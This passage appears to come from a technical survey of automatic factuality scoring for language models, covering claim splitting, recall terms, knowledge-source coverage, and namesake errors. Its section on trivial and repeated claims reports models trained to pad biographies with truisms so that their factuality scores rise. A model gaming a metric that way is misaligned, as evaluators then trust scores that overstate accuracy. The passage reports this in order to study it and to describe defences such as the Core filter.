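Three annotators compared the two pipelines' claims for the same texts and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. In a second study, people checked 320 claims from model answers against the Google results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 9, and were inconclusive for the other 135. So when VeriScore marks a claim "unsupported", the search was usually inconclusive. One such claim was that Japanese people first encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. Song and colleagues searched at length and found nothing for or against it.

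SAFE also introduced a recall term, which VeriScore adopted, so that a model can't score well by saying very little. If a text has N claims, of which S are supported:

P = S/N

R = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if S = 0

K is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. SAFE bases it on the answer length people prefer, and VeriScore uses the median number of claims the tested models produce for that kind of prompt. The choice of K strongly affects scores. *HalluLens* reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, 92.8, but scored only 73.5 with K at 64 because it wrote less.

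The recall term lowers scores for under-documented topics even when the model makes no mistakes. VeriScore's K for biographies was 26. Suppose the search engine can find support for only five claims about a person. A model that writes exactly those five has a precision of 1 and a recall of 5/26, so its F1@K is 0.32, the highest score possible for any text about that person. A model writing about a famous person could score 1 by making 26 supported claims.

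Longer answers can also be less accurate. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. Precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500, mainly because the model ran out of facts it could produce reliably. A high K therefore pushes models towards their least reliable claims.

Zhao and colleagues measured precision with a pipeline of their own, BAFE. It checks each claim against a Wikipedia page and runs a single Google search for those that the page doesn't support. They compared three pipelines on 786 claims from biographies, which annotators had checked with the whole internet at their disposal:

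| Pipeline | Agreement with people | Cost per text | Minutes per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

FActScore does badly here partly because it checks whether one Wikipedia page supports a claim, while the annotators judged whether the claim was true. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it rejected the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because that fact is on the film's page but not on Flaherty's. BAFE's second step recovers such claims, but it can't catch false claims that passed the first step, so it can only raise a score.

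Web search may matter less for well-covered topics. *FactAlign* (2024) describes running SAFE with a Wikipedia search instead of Google. Across texts, the counts from this version correlated with those from the original at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims. But GPT-4 generated the prompts, so they probably leaned towards well-documented subjects. The Wikipedia version could also have given consistently lower scores despite the high correlations.

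### The pipelines of 2025 and 2026

VeriScore is slow. A typical text of 14 sentences and 23 claims takes 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches and 23 more model calls to judge them. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) runs one search per sentence instead of one per claim, then uses a small model trained to extract and judge all the claims in one pass. The paper reports a 6.6-fold speed-up, but its average times per text, about 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 for VeriFastScore, imply a factor of 4.5.

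VeriFastScore's scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80 for single texts and 0.94 for whole models. These figures measure only agreement with VeriScore, whose errors VeriFastScore also learned. VeriFastScore gave the same verdict as VeriScore on 66% of VeriScore's claims, gave a different verdict on 18%, and missed 15%.

The two scores also define recall differently. VeriScore counts only supported claims, while VeriFastScore counts all claims, so even false ones can raise recall. A text with 20 claims, half of them supported, gets an F1@20 of 0.50 under VeriScore's formula and 0.67 under VeriFastScore's.

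FaStFact, also from 2025, saves money by having the fact-checking model judge many claims from memory and searching only for the rest. For those, it uses passages from full web pages instead of search snippets.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) checks simple sentences whole and splits only complex ones. It measures a sentence's complexity by the pattern of connections between the people, places and things in it. For complex sentences, it checks each connection, then rewrites any unresolved parts as new claims and searches again.

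They compared their pipeline with its rivals on model-generated answers that people had already checked. The costs below are for general texts, but the accuracy figures also include two sets of scientific answers. "Coverage" means the share of checkable sentences on which a pipeline gave any verdict. All the pipelines used GPT-4o-mini, except VeriFastScore, which has its own model.

| Pipeline | Units checked per text | Searches per text | Coverage | Balanced accuracy |
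|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 94.0 | 94.0 | 96.4% | 53.5% |
| VeriScore | 33.6 | 33.6 | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| VeriFastScore | 28.3 | 19.6 | 87.9% | 58.4% |
| FaStFact | 17.3 | 4.7 | 44.1% | 59.1% |
| ElementCheck | 17.5 | 21.3 | 80.9% | 64.8% |

SAFE's result on the ElementCheck test is barely better than chance, yet it agreed with people on 84.5% of claims in the test by Zhao and colleagues. This may be partly because a system that accepts almost every claim gets high agreement when most claims are true, but not high balanced accuracy. The ElementCheck test also grades whole sentences, so one wrong verdict on a fragment is enough to make the result for the sentence wrong, which puts a pipeline that splits text as finely as SAFE at a disadvantage. The test comes from a competitor of the other four, so its ranking needs independent confirmation.

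ElementCheck's advantage over VeriScore depends on whether the test separates refuted sentences from unverifiable ones. On 2,468 sentences that VeriScore, FaStFact and ElementCheck all covered, VeriScore and ElementCheck were about equally good at telling supported sentences from the rest (74.4% and 73.8%). When the sentences had to be sorted into supported, refuted and unverifiable, ElementCheck scored 57.1% and VeriScore 51.8%, where chance is 33%.

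In a version that didn't use sentence complexity, adding the second search raised the share of unsupported sentences the program caught from 16% to 52%, but lowered the share of supported sentences it accepted from 95% to 89%. Fetching twenty results instead of ten in a single search didn't help.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives partial credit when only some of a claim is wrong. VeriScore treats the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" as one claim, so a wrong year makes the whole claim unsupported. TriQua separates the core statement from its two qualifiers, the date and the exclusion, so a sentence with a wrong year loses only a third of the credit. On 157 of the ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore study, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 7.9 to 8.5 points, depending on the model that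 ran it, a small improvement over VeriScore's 8.7 to 9.0.

### One biography under two pipelines

Suppose a model writes this about Ana Reis, the invented botanist:

"Ana Reis, born in 1961, is a Portuguese botanist. She has described twelve species of moss and runs the herbarium at the city museum. Her work is an inspiration to young scientists."

Every checkable claim in it is true except the year. Her Wikipedia article says only that she is a Portuguese botanist born in 1962. A web search also finds the newspaper profile, which mentions the moss and the herbarium and gives the wrong year.

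A pipeline in the style of FActScore splits the text finely and keeps everything:

| Claim | Supported by Wikipedia? | Supported by the web? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana Reis is a person | Yes | Yes |
| Ana Reis is Portuguese | Yes | Yes |
| Ana Reis is a botanist | Yes | Yes |
| Ana Reis was born in 1961 | No | No (sources conflict) |
| She has described species of moss | No | Yes |
| She has described twelve species of moss | No | Yes |
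| She runs a herbarium | No | Yes |
| The herbarium is at the city museum | No | Yes |
| Her work is an inspiration to young scientists | No | No |
| Score | 3/9 = 33% | 7/9 = 78% |

A pipeline in the style of VeriScore drops the opinion and keeps related details together:

| Claim | Supported by Wikipedia? | Supported by the web? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana Reis is a Portuguese botanist | Yes | Yes |
| Ana Reis was born in 1961 | No | No (sources conflict) |
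| The botanist Ana Reis has described twelve species of moss | No | Yes |
| The botanist Ana Reis runs the herbarium at the city museum | No | Yes |
| Score | 1/4 = 25% | 3/4 = 75% |

FActScore checks claims against Wikipedia, and VeriScore checks them against the web. The same text scores 33% with FActScore and 75% with VeriScore, almost entirely because of the different sources. Changing only how the text is split into claims moves the score by 3 to 8 points, while changing only the source moves it by 45 to 50.

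The recall term can undo this. If other models wrote longer biographies and K were 10, the text's recall would be 3/10 and its F1@K would be 43%. Precision also depends on the search results. If Google returned only the newspaper profile, the wrong year would be marked as supported and precision would be 100%.

### Trivial and repeated claims

Splitting affected the score only slightly in this example, but a model can be trained to exploit it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, trained two models to fill biographies with statements that are true of almost anyone. Mistral 7B's FActScore rose from 54.0% for its normal biographies to 83.0% for the trivial ones. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% with trivial biographies. Mistral's SAFE score also rose, from 61.7% to 84.8%.

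Padding can also appear without any such training. From one sentence about Napoleon's house on St Helena, SAFE extracted "Longwood House is a place", "Longwood House is a Napoleonic Museum" and two more versions of the second claim. Another claim it extracted was "3.2 is a number".

Core filters claims between the splitting and checking steps. It weights each claim by how surprising it would be to someone who knew only truisms such as "this person exists". It then picks the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim entails another. With Core, Mistral's normal biographies scored 49.6%, its trivial ones 36.2%, and GPT-2's 0.7%.

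Whether padding favours famous topics depends on what the knowledge source contains. If a text has n claims, of which a share p are supported, adding t supported trivial claims raises its score by:

(1 − p) × t/(n + t)

Padding a text with trivial claims raises a low score more than a high one. Adding ten trivial claims to thirty substantive ones raises one text's score from 80% to 85% and another's from 20% to 40%. Among people who have a Wikipedia page, padding therefore narrows the gap in scores between texts about famous people and texts about obscure ones.

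If a person has no Wikipedia page, the scorer may find no support even for "Ana Reis is a botanist". The same padding would then lower a score of 20% to 15%. Padding therefore favors topics with at least a short article over topics with none. Jiang and colleagues didn't test this, because everyone in their biography data had a page.

Repetition favours familiar topics more directly, because a model must know a true fact before it can repeat it. When Jiang and colleagues trained GPT-2 to repeat easy facts about each person instead of stating truisms, it got a FActScore of 35.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mistral. They suspect that GPT-2 knew too little about the people.

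### Claims that lose their context

FActScore's splitter produced the claim "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of Lanny Flaherty. The claim doesn't name the actor. A checker that reads only Flaherty's page can guess that "his" refers to him, but a web search for the claim as written could return pages about almost any actor.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) lists five requirements for splitting a sentence into claims well. Each claim should be checkable, follow from the original sentence, make sense by itself and be about as detailed as the verifier can handle. Together, the claims should cover everything checkable in the sentence.

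They also measured how much the splitter matters when the verifier stays the same. FActScore's prompt split single sentences from biographies written by ChatGPT into an average of 11.1 claims, and VeriScore's prompt split them into 2.9. A sentence passed only if all its claims did. Balanced accuracy was 72.6% with FActScore's claims and 82.3% with VeriScore's. Splitting a sentence into more claims gives the verifier more chances to reject a correct sentence, and leaves each claim with less of the context needed to find the right evidence.

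This fault probably favours famous topics whenever the pipeline searches the web. A search for "The museum opened in 1998" is likely to return the best-known museum that fits. That works if the text was about that museum, but if it was about a small one, the search finds evidence about the wrong place and a true claim may fail. VeriFastScore seems especially prone to this because it uses whole sentences as queries without first replacing their pronouns. Rajendhran and colleagues acknowledge that vague sentences can bring back irrelevant or insufficient evidence.

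### Two people with the same name

A text can also be false even though every claim in it is supported. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked Llama 2 for a biography of Dick Hanley and gave it Wikipedia passages to work from. The model described an Olympic swimmer who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The swimmer was born in 1936 but died in 2022, and the man who died in 1970 was a football coach with the same name. Wikipedia supports each claim for one Hanley or the other, so the biography's FActScore is 100%.

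Their corrected version, D-FActScore, first sorts the claims into groups that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then links each group i to the best-matching person in the knowledge source and checks the group against C_i, the part of the source about that person:

D-FActScore(y) = (1/|A_y|) × Σ_i Σ_{a in group i} 1[C_i supports a]

The Hanley biography gets 67%. Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people in Wikipedia, and had annotators score 100 biographies from each of three models:

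| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama beats Tulu on the first score because it copied more faithfully from the passages, but loses on the second because it was worse at distinguishing between the people in them. The automatic version of D-FActScore ranks the models correctly but gives scores 4 to 8 points too high.

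Most pipelines judge each claim by itself, and the problem with namesakes is one result. Chiang and Lee give another example, a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because no mountain in Japan is higher than Mount Fuji. Both facts are right, but the causal link is nonsense. *FactReasoner* (2025) describes a pipeline that judges claims together. It builds a network of the logical relations between the claims and the retrieved passages, then calculates each claim's probability given all the others.

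Mixing up namesakes can raise or lower the score of text about an obscure person, so it doesn't consistently favour famous topics. The text can get too high a FActScore if the person shares a name with someone famous, because the famous person's page may support false claims about the obscure one. D-FActScore removes that advantage but can wrongly lower the score. It has to link every group of claims to someone in the knowledge source, and if the obscure person isn't there, it may pick the famous namesake, whose page won't support true claims about the obscure person. Everyone in Chiang and Lee's data had a Wikipedia page. As future work, they suggest handling people without one, such as a doctoral student, by matching web pages that belong to the same person, such as a LinkedIn profile and a list of publications.

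## Choosing the knowledge source and measuring what it covers

Two equally accurate texts will get different scores when the knowledge source covers one text's subject better than the other's, even if the pipeline does well at splitting the texts into claims, searching for evidence and judging each claim. A formula shows how large the difference can be.

### How coverage enters the score

Four quantities determine a text's expected score:

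- t, the share of its claims that are true
- c, coverage, here the share of those true claims that the source contains
- s, the chance that the pipeline marks a claim as supported if it is true and in the source
- f, the chance that the pipeline marks any other claim as supported

A share tc of the claims is both true and in the source, and the pipeline accepts a share s of these. The other 1 − tc are false, or true but missing from the source, and the pipeline accepts a share f of them. Adding the two gives:

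S = tcs + (1 − tc)f

Suppose that 90% of a text's claims are true, that s is 0.95 and that f is 0.05:

| Coverage | True and in the source (tc) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.855 | 82% |
| 0.75 | 0.675 | 66% |
| 0.50 | 0.450 | 46% |
| 0.25 | 0.225 | 25% |

The score falls by about 8 points for each 10-point drop in coverage, although the text in the last row is as accurate as the text in the first.

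The VeriScore-style pipeline extracted four claims from the biography of Ana Reis, the invented botanist. Three are true, so t is 0.75. Wikipedia contains one of those three and the web contains all of them, so c is 1/3 for Wikipedia and 1 for the web. With perfect verdicts, the formula gives 25% and 75%, the same as before.

The formula includes truth and coverage only as a product, so a text that is 90% true with coverage of 50% gets the same score as one that is 50% true with coverage of 90%. Scoring more texts or using a better verifier won't distinguish the two cases. An evaluator who knows s and f can calculate the product, since tc = (S − f)/(s − f), but has to measure coverage separately to get t. Measuring coverage requires a set of true claims from somewhere other than the source, and a sample of 100 estimates it only to within about 10 percentage points either way. In the third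 row of the table, an evaluator who measured coverage as 0.6 instead of 0.5 would conclude that the text was 75% true instead of 90%.

Coverage also depends on what the model writes. If it writes only that Reis is a Portuguese botanist, her short Wikipedia article covers the whole text. Models train on Wikipedia, so the true statements they write are probably more likely to appear there than true statements picked at random.

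The formula gives the score as tc, where t is the share of the text's claims that are true and c is the share of those true claims that the source covers. It assumes that the source contains no errors. If the source repeats a share e of the text's false claims, the score becomes tc + (1 − t)e. With e at 0.2, this adds 2 percentage points to the score of a text that is 90% true and 14 points to one that is 30% true, so errors in the source raise the scores of less accurate texts more.

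### An encyclopedia written from memory

Most evaluations start from a list of subjects that have Wikipedia pages, which hides part of the coverage problem. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, let the model choose the subjects instead. They had language models write an encyclopedia without looking anything up:

1. The model writes an article about the American engineer Vannevar Bush and marks names that could have articles of their own, like links in Wikipedia.
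2. A program merges different spellings of a name. The model then discards generic terms such as "engineer" and removes duplicates.
3. The model writes an article on each remaining subject, and the process repeats.

OpenAI's GPT-5-mini generated about a million articles this way, up to six links away from Bush. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B generated about 120,000 each. Of 1,000 GPT-5-mini articles drawn at random, only 567 were about subjects that have a page in English Wikipedia.

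GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, extracts up to ten claims from an article and compares them with the subject's full Wikipedia page. The software finds that page using only the subject's name, so the article's text can't affect which page is used as evidence. The model labels each claim supported, refuted or unverifiable, and is told never to label a claim refuted just because the page doesn't mention it. The software also changes "refuted" to "unverifiable" when the model's explanation contains a phrase such as "does not mention", which affected 2.3% of the refuted verdicts.

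A human annotator reviewed 99 of the judge's verdicts, 33 of each kind, and agreed with 88% of the supported ones, 82% of the refuted ones and 94% of the unverifiable ones. The annotator could see the judge's verdicts, which may have encouraged agreement. The published figures also conflict. Agreement on 82% of the 33 refuted verdicts means 27 claims, but the annotator is reported to have labelled only 24 claims as refuted. The check is good enough to support trusting a large change in the supported share, but small differences in the refuted share are less reliable.

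These are the results for GPT-5-mini. The percentages cover only subjects with a Wikipedia page.

| Links from Bush | Articles sampled | With a Wikipedia page | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable | Possible share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 94–98% |
| 2 | 200 | 184 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% | 85–99% |
| 3 | 200 | 168 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% | 80–99% |
| 4 | 200 | 134 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% | 73–99% |
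| 5 | 200 | 111 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% | 69–99% |
| 6 | 200 | 102 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% | 56–99% |
| Random sample | 1,000 | 567 | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% | 68–99% |

The supported share falls from 94% to 56% and the unverifiable share rises from 4% to 43%, while the refuted share never exceeds 2%. The first row covers only ten articles, but the supported share keeps falling in the rows below it, which have larger samples.

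Short pages could explain this trend, since a page of three paragraphs leaves out most true details. Missing pages can't be the cause, because the percentages exclude subjects without a page. If an evaluator included those subjects and counted every claim about them as unsupported, the supported share would drop from 56% to 29% at six links and from 68% to 39% in the random sample.

Coverage also varied by topic. In runs restricted to one topic, 83% of DeepSeek's subjects on the US civil rights movement had a Wikipedia page, and 17% of its claims about them were unverifiable. For Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, the figures were 70% and 25%.

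A model's choice of subjects affects its score. On a sample of subjects that all three models had written about, Wikipedia supported 88.6% of GPT-5-mini's claims, 85.8% of DeepSeek's and 79.1% of Llama's. On samples of each model's own subjects, which were less likely to have a Wikipedia page, the figures fell to 78.6%, 77.6% and 64.5%.

### What three verdicts can say about truth

The last column of the table is based on the assumption that supported claims are true and refuted claims are false. Unverifiable claims could be either, so the share of true claims lies between the supported share and 100% minus the refuted share. That range is 94 to 98% near the start and 56 to 99% six links away, so GPT-5-mini's accuracy may not have fallen at all, or may have fallen by about 40 points.

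Saeed and Razniewski favour the first reading. They write that "the model is not asserting more falsehoods at depth" and that the evaluation does not cover all of the model's knowledge. They cite the low share of refuted claims and the stable precision, which was 97.9% at one link and 96.5% at six. They define precision as supported claims divided by supported plus refuted claims.

This kind of precision leaves unverifiable claims out of the total, so it measures accuracy only if those claims are true about as often as the rest. Let u be the share of unverifiable claims that are true. Then:

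t = supported share + u × unverifiable share

The range near the start has a lower end of 94% true. For the articles six links out to be at least that accurate, u, the share of their unverifiable claims that are true, would have to be at least (94 − 56)/43, or 88%.

A low refuted share is poor evidence that a model rarely invents details, because a source usually contains nothing about an invented detail. Suppose a model invents a medal that Ana Reis won in Lisbon in 2007. Her short Wikipedia article gives only her nationality, profession and birth year, so the medal is unverifiable. The article could refute it only if it contained an incompatible statement, such as that she has never won an award. It can easily refute a wrong birth year, but most of what a model might invent about her would concern something else.

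The refuted share is roughly (1 − t)r, where r is the chance that the source contradicts a false claim. This chance shrinks as pages get thinner. Suppose r were 50% near the start and 5% six links out. Given the observed refuted shares of 2% and 1%, 4% of claims would be false near the start and 20% far out. These values of r are made up, but they fit the table, so the refuted share could have halved even if the share of false claims rose fivefold.

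The refuted share also seems to depend on something other than distance. In a smaller test with the same model and settings, the judge labeled 4.5% of claims from 500 articles as refuted and 6.0% as unverifiable. The 4.5% is more than twice the highest refuted share in the table.

In *LLMPEDIA*, a follow-up paper from September 2026, Saeed and Razniewski partly concede the point. They describe the unverifiable claims as "long-tail knowledge or plausible hallucination, the evidence cannot tell" and warn that some of the encyclopedia's subjects may not exist. But they still call the model's dominant failure "silence, not error".

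One example supports the original reading. Wikipedia supported four of ten claims about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and the other six could not be verified there. A search of selected websites then found support for five of those six. But academic conferences publish a lot about themselves online, so this example is weak evidence about obscure subjects in general.

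The selected websites also had usable evidence on 311 of the 433 subjects in the random sample that have no Wikipedia page. The judge marked 57.6% of the claims about these 311 subjects as supported, 0.6% as refuted and 41.8% as unverifiable, so the share of true claims could again fall within a wide range, from 58% to 99%. The calculation excludes the other 122 subjects, which would probably include any that the model invented.

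### The comparison with Grokipedia

The same ambiguity affects comparisons between systems. Saeed and Razniewski compared LLMpedia with Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. They took 1,000 titles from Wikipedia's most edited articles, had GPT-5-mini write an article for each from memory, and checked up to ten claims from each version.

| | LLMpedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by Wikipedia | 86.0% | 79.1% |
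| Refuted by Wikipedia | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Unverifiable in Wikipedia | 13.3% | 19.1% |
| Supported by selected websites | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| Average length in words | 2,016 | 7,376 |

They conclude that LLMpedia is more factual, even though Grokipedia's wording is much closer to Wikipedia's. But the bounds overlap, so either could be more factual. The share of true claims could be 86 to 99% for LLMpedia and 79 to 98% for Grokipedia. Grokipedia's articles are also more than three times as long, so they may contain more true details that Wikipedia lacks. When claims are checked against the selected websites, LLMpedia's lead shrinks from 6.9 points to 2.9.

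The difference in refuted claims is better evidence that Grokipedia makes more mistakes. Both systems wrote about the same subjects, so the judge had similar chances of finding contradictions in Wikipedia. But the difference is one claim in a hundred, and the judge agreed least with the human annotator on refuted verdicts.

### How much of the fall for rare people is coverage?

The same question applies to the fall in ChatGPT's factual precision from 80% to 16% that Min and colleagues reported in 2023. They sorted people into five levels of rarity by the number of views of their Wikipedia page or the number of times Wikipedia mentioned them, whichever was higher. That number was below 100 for the rarest group and above 100,000 for the most frequent. People who rarely appear in Wikipedia probably also have thin pages, so rarity and low coverage occur together in this experiment.

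All three systems did worse on rarer people. PerplexityAI could search the web, but its factual precision still fell by half from the most frequent group to the least frequent. This drop could come from poor search results, confusion between people, or true details from the web that counted as unsupported because Wikipedia lacks them.

Min and colleagues searched the web to check 30 of ChatGPT's claims about rarer people that were unsupported by Wikipedia, and found support for 3. They concluded that Wikipedia mentions most of the important information available elsewhere.

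With only 30 claims, the 10% rate has a 95% interval of about 2 to 27%. Applied to the rarest group, these rates would raise ChatGPT's 16% as follows:

| Unsupported claims with support on the web | Corrected precision |
|---|---|
| 2% | 18% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 27% | 39% |

Even the upper end of the interval accounts for only about 23 points of the 64-point gap between famous and rare topics. Some true claims are missing from the web too, so the correction could be larger. Still, most of ChatGPT's drop in score probably came from a real lack of knowledge.

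That result can't be applied directly to GPT-5-mini, a much later model that may invent less. But it shows that the 88% needed for the optimistic reading of LLMpedia can't be assumed. To settle the question, people would need to audit unsupported claims from the model under test.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger comparison of five training methods meant to make models more factual, all applied to Llama 3.1 8B. The original model and the trained versions each wrote nearly 500 biographies. The same automatic verifier judged every claim twice, once against ten web search results and once against the person's page in a 2023 copy of Wikipedia.

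The original model's factual precision was 35.1% with web evidence and 14.0% with Wikipedia. The web supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia supported, but Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported. The two scores imply that the web supported about a quarter of the claims that Wikipedia did not. That is more than the 10% that Min and colleagues found, but within their interval.

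Wikipedia's coverage here would be about 40% if every web-supported claim were true and the web contained every true claim, but neither assumption holds exactly. The Wikipedia check also used a simple keyword search over 25-word passages, which may have missed some claims that are on the page.

The source also changed the ranking of the training methods. Two of them, FLAME and FactGRPO, scored slightly below the original model with web evidence and above it with Wikipedia. An evaluator who used only Wikipedia would have reported a statistically significant gain for FactGRPO that the web evidence doesn't show. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the source affected the scores more than changing the training method.

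### Adding more of Wikipedia

An easier way to widen coverage is to use more of Wikipedia than the subject's own page. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues tested this in *The Chronicles of RIDIC* (2026) on a dataset of 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models. Within each category, they divided the subjects by 2024 page views into most viewed, middle and least viewed groups, each with a third of the category's total views. The most viewed group of rivers contained only 81 rivers.

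GPT-5, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B wrote a text about each subject. A FActScore-style pipeline then scored the same texts with three sets of evidence: the subject's page, that page plus the top ten results of a Wikipedia search, and a set that added pages linking to the subject. It used the last set only for the least viewed subjects. These are the scores for two of the models, in percent:

| | Most viewed: page | Most viewed: + search | Least viewed: page | Least viewed: + search | Least viewed: + linking pages |
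|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, rivers | 74 | 66 | 50 | 53 | 52 |
| GPT-5, disasters | 88 | 76 | 63 | 62 | 59 |
| GPT-5, cars | 77 | 67 | 63 | 59 | 55 |
| Llama, rivers | 58 | 55 | 25 | 29 | 29 |
| Llama, disasters | 72 | 70 | 43 | 48 | 49 |
| Llama, cars | 53 | 52 | 32 | 35 | 35 |

For the least viewed subjects, the search results raised Llama's scores by 3 to 5 points and Qwen's by 1 to 4. They raised GPT-5's scores only on rivers. A score can rise when the search results support a claim that the subject's own page doesn't. For example, GPT-5 wrote that the storm Edouard brought heavy rain, which the checker could confirm only once it had the search results.

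For the most viewed subjects, every score fell. Adding documents can't remove information from a source, so the checking must have caused the drop. The verifier receives only the five paragraphs the search ranks highest, and paragraphs from other pages can push out the one that confirms the claim. In the formula, c rose or stayed the same while s fell.

The gap between popular and obscure subjects therefore shrank partly because scores for popular subjects fell. For GPT-5's texts about cars, the gap narrowed from 14 points to 8, but both scores fell. A smaller gap is evidence of fairer scoring only if the score for obscure subjects has risen.

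Extra pages can also be about the wrong subject. English Wikipedia lists eight rivers called Colorado River, and a search for the name may return pages about any of them. Choosing pages that link to the subject's article avoids this mistake, because the link identifies the river.

The dataset understates the coverage problem because Braslavski and colleagues had to leave out the worst-covered subjects. Wikidata lists about 426,000 rivers, but only about 41,000 have an English Wikipedia page. They excluded pages that editors had marked as stubs (too short and incomplete), which left about 18,000 rivers. They also excluded pages under 200 characters, which contained almost nothing to check a text against.

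Another test, in which coverage matters much less, compared each river's length in Wikidata with the length in the model's text. Llama's typical error (root mean square) was 84 km for the most viewed rivers and 223 km for the least viewed, which tend to be shorter. GPT-5's errors were 51 km and 99 km. The models do know less about obscure rivers, so part of the gap in their factuality scores reflects a real difference in accuracy.

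### Other languages

Checking text in another language requires choosing an edition of Wikipedia. Braslavski and colleagues had the models write about the same subjects in Chinese and checked the texts against Chinese Wikipedia. GPT-5's overall score for rivers was 38%, compared with 55% in English. Adding search results lowered the Chinese score to 20%, probably because the pipeline ranked Chinese passages badly. In a test on translated data from the FActScore study, the Chinese pipeline's scores were on average about 8 points below the human ones, so part of the difference between the languages comes from the checker.

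The alternative is to translate the text into English and check it against the larger English Wikipedia. *Multi-FAct* (2024) describes a version of FActScore that does this. To test it, the researchers translated the original FActScore texts into other languages and ran them through the pipeline. The resulting scores correlated with the human scores about as well as before, so translation added little error.

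Translation fixes the imbalance between language editions but not the gaps in English Wikipedia. According to Braslavski and colleagues, the multilingual study found that models write more accurately about people from the West, whatever the language. English Wikipedia also covers those people better, which alone would produce the same pattern even if the models were equally accurate about everyone.

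### Wikipedia, the open web or selected sites

Every source leaves out true claims, and every source contains some false ones.

Wikipedia's advantages are that anyone can use the same frozen copy and that it rarely contradicts itself. Its weakness, apart from the gaps, is that the references given for many statements don't support them. Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, examined articles about notable people. About 20% of the claims in the opening sections had no support in the rest of the article, and about 27% of the claims they annotated in the main text had no support in the publicly accessible sources cited. Unsupported claims aren't necessarily false, whether they come from Wikipedia or a model, but a checker that treats Wikipedia as the final authority accepts all of Wikipedia's.

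Wikidata is easier for a program to use but has mistakes of its own. In September 2025 it gave the length of the Chicago River as 1.6 miles, while Wikipedia gave 156. A checker using Wikidata would have marked a claim with the correct length as false.

The open web contains far more, including Wardere's memoir and the newspaper profile of Reis. But the profile gives the wrong birth year, and the web also contains pages about namesakes and a growing amount of machine-written text, such as Grokipedia and LLMpedia's million articles, most of which nobody has checked. A scorer could count a false claim by GPT-5-mini as supported because of an article that GPT-5-mini wrote. Known sites of this kind are easy to block, but text copied from them is much harder to recognise.

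People also disagree about which web pages are reliable. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes choosing between selected sites and the open web as a trade-off between coverage and trust. Its assessors objected to opinion pieces, partisan outlets and a PDF with no publisher or bibliography. Several also objected to Wikipedia because anyone can edit it. One was unsure about a text that cited no sources but whose author had long experience in the field. A text like that may be the best evidence available on a new or specialised subject.

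The third option is a list of approved sites. Saeed and Razniewski gave 133 websites a quality score from 0 to 100. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* got 100, the journal *Nature* 95 and the medical site WebMD 72. Unlisted sites with addresses ending in .edu, .gov or .org got 70, and other unlisted sites got 35. The program read full pages only from sites that scored at least 60, and used at most three pages per subject.

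In the random sample of 1,000 articles, this list covered 779 subjects and Wikipedia covered 567, but the list supported a smaller share of the claims about the subjects it covered (56.5%, compared with 68.4% for Wikipedia). If claims about subjects without evidence are counted as unsupported, the list supported about 44% of all claims and Wikipedia about 39%.

The list is also geographically skewed. Most of its universities are American or British, and none is in Africa, Asia or Latin America. The default scores have a similar effect because American universities and government agencies mostly have addresses ending in .edu or .gov, while a Portuguese university's usually ends in .pt. The newspaper profile of Reis and her CV on a Portuguese university's website would both get 35, so the program wouldn't read either, but it would read an American college's page about moss.

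An evaluator can avoid this by choosing sites that suit the subject, such as herbarium catalogues and botanical journals for Reis. Building such a collection takes expert help, and the evaluator also has to measure its coverage. Test claims taken from the same journals would make coverage look nearly complete, so the claims have to come from elsewhere, such as from botanists who haven't seen the collection.

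## Choosing the search tool and the fact-checking model

A pipeline can reject a true claim even when the knowledge source contains the evidence for it. The search may miss the right passage, or the fact-checking model may misjudge it. In the coverage formula, s is the chance that the pipeline accepts a true claim that the source contains. It depends on both steps:

s = ha + (1 − h)m

- h is the chance that the search finds the evidence
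- a is the chance that the fact-checking model accepts a true claim when it has the evidence
- m is the chance that it accepts a true claim without the evidence, for example from memory

If these are higher for famous topics than for obscure ones, scores will favour famous topics even when coverage is perfect.

### Searching by word and by meaning

Older search tools compare words. The standard one, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. In a search for "Ana Reis has described twelve species of moss", Reis's name counts for much more than "described", so BM25 gives a high rank to passages that mention her.

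Dense retrieval compares meanings instead:

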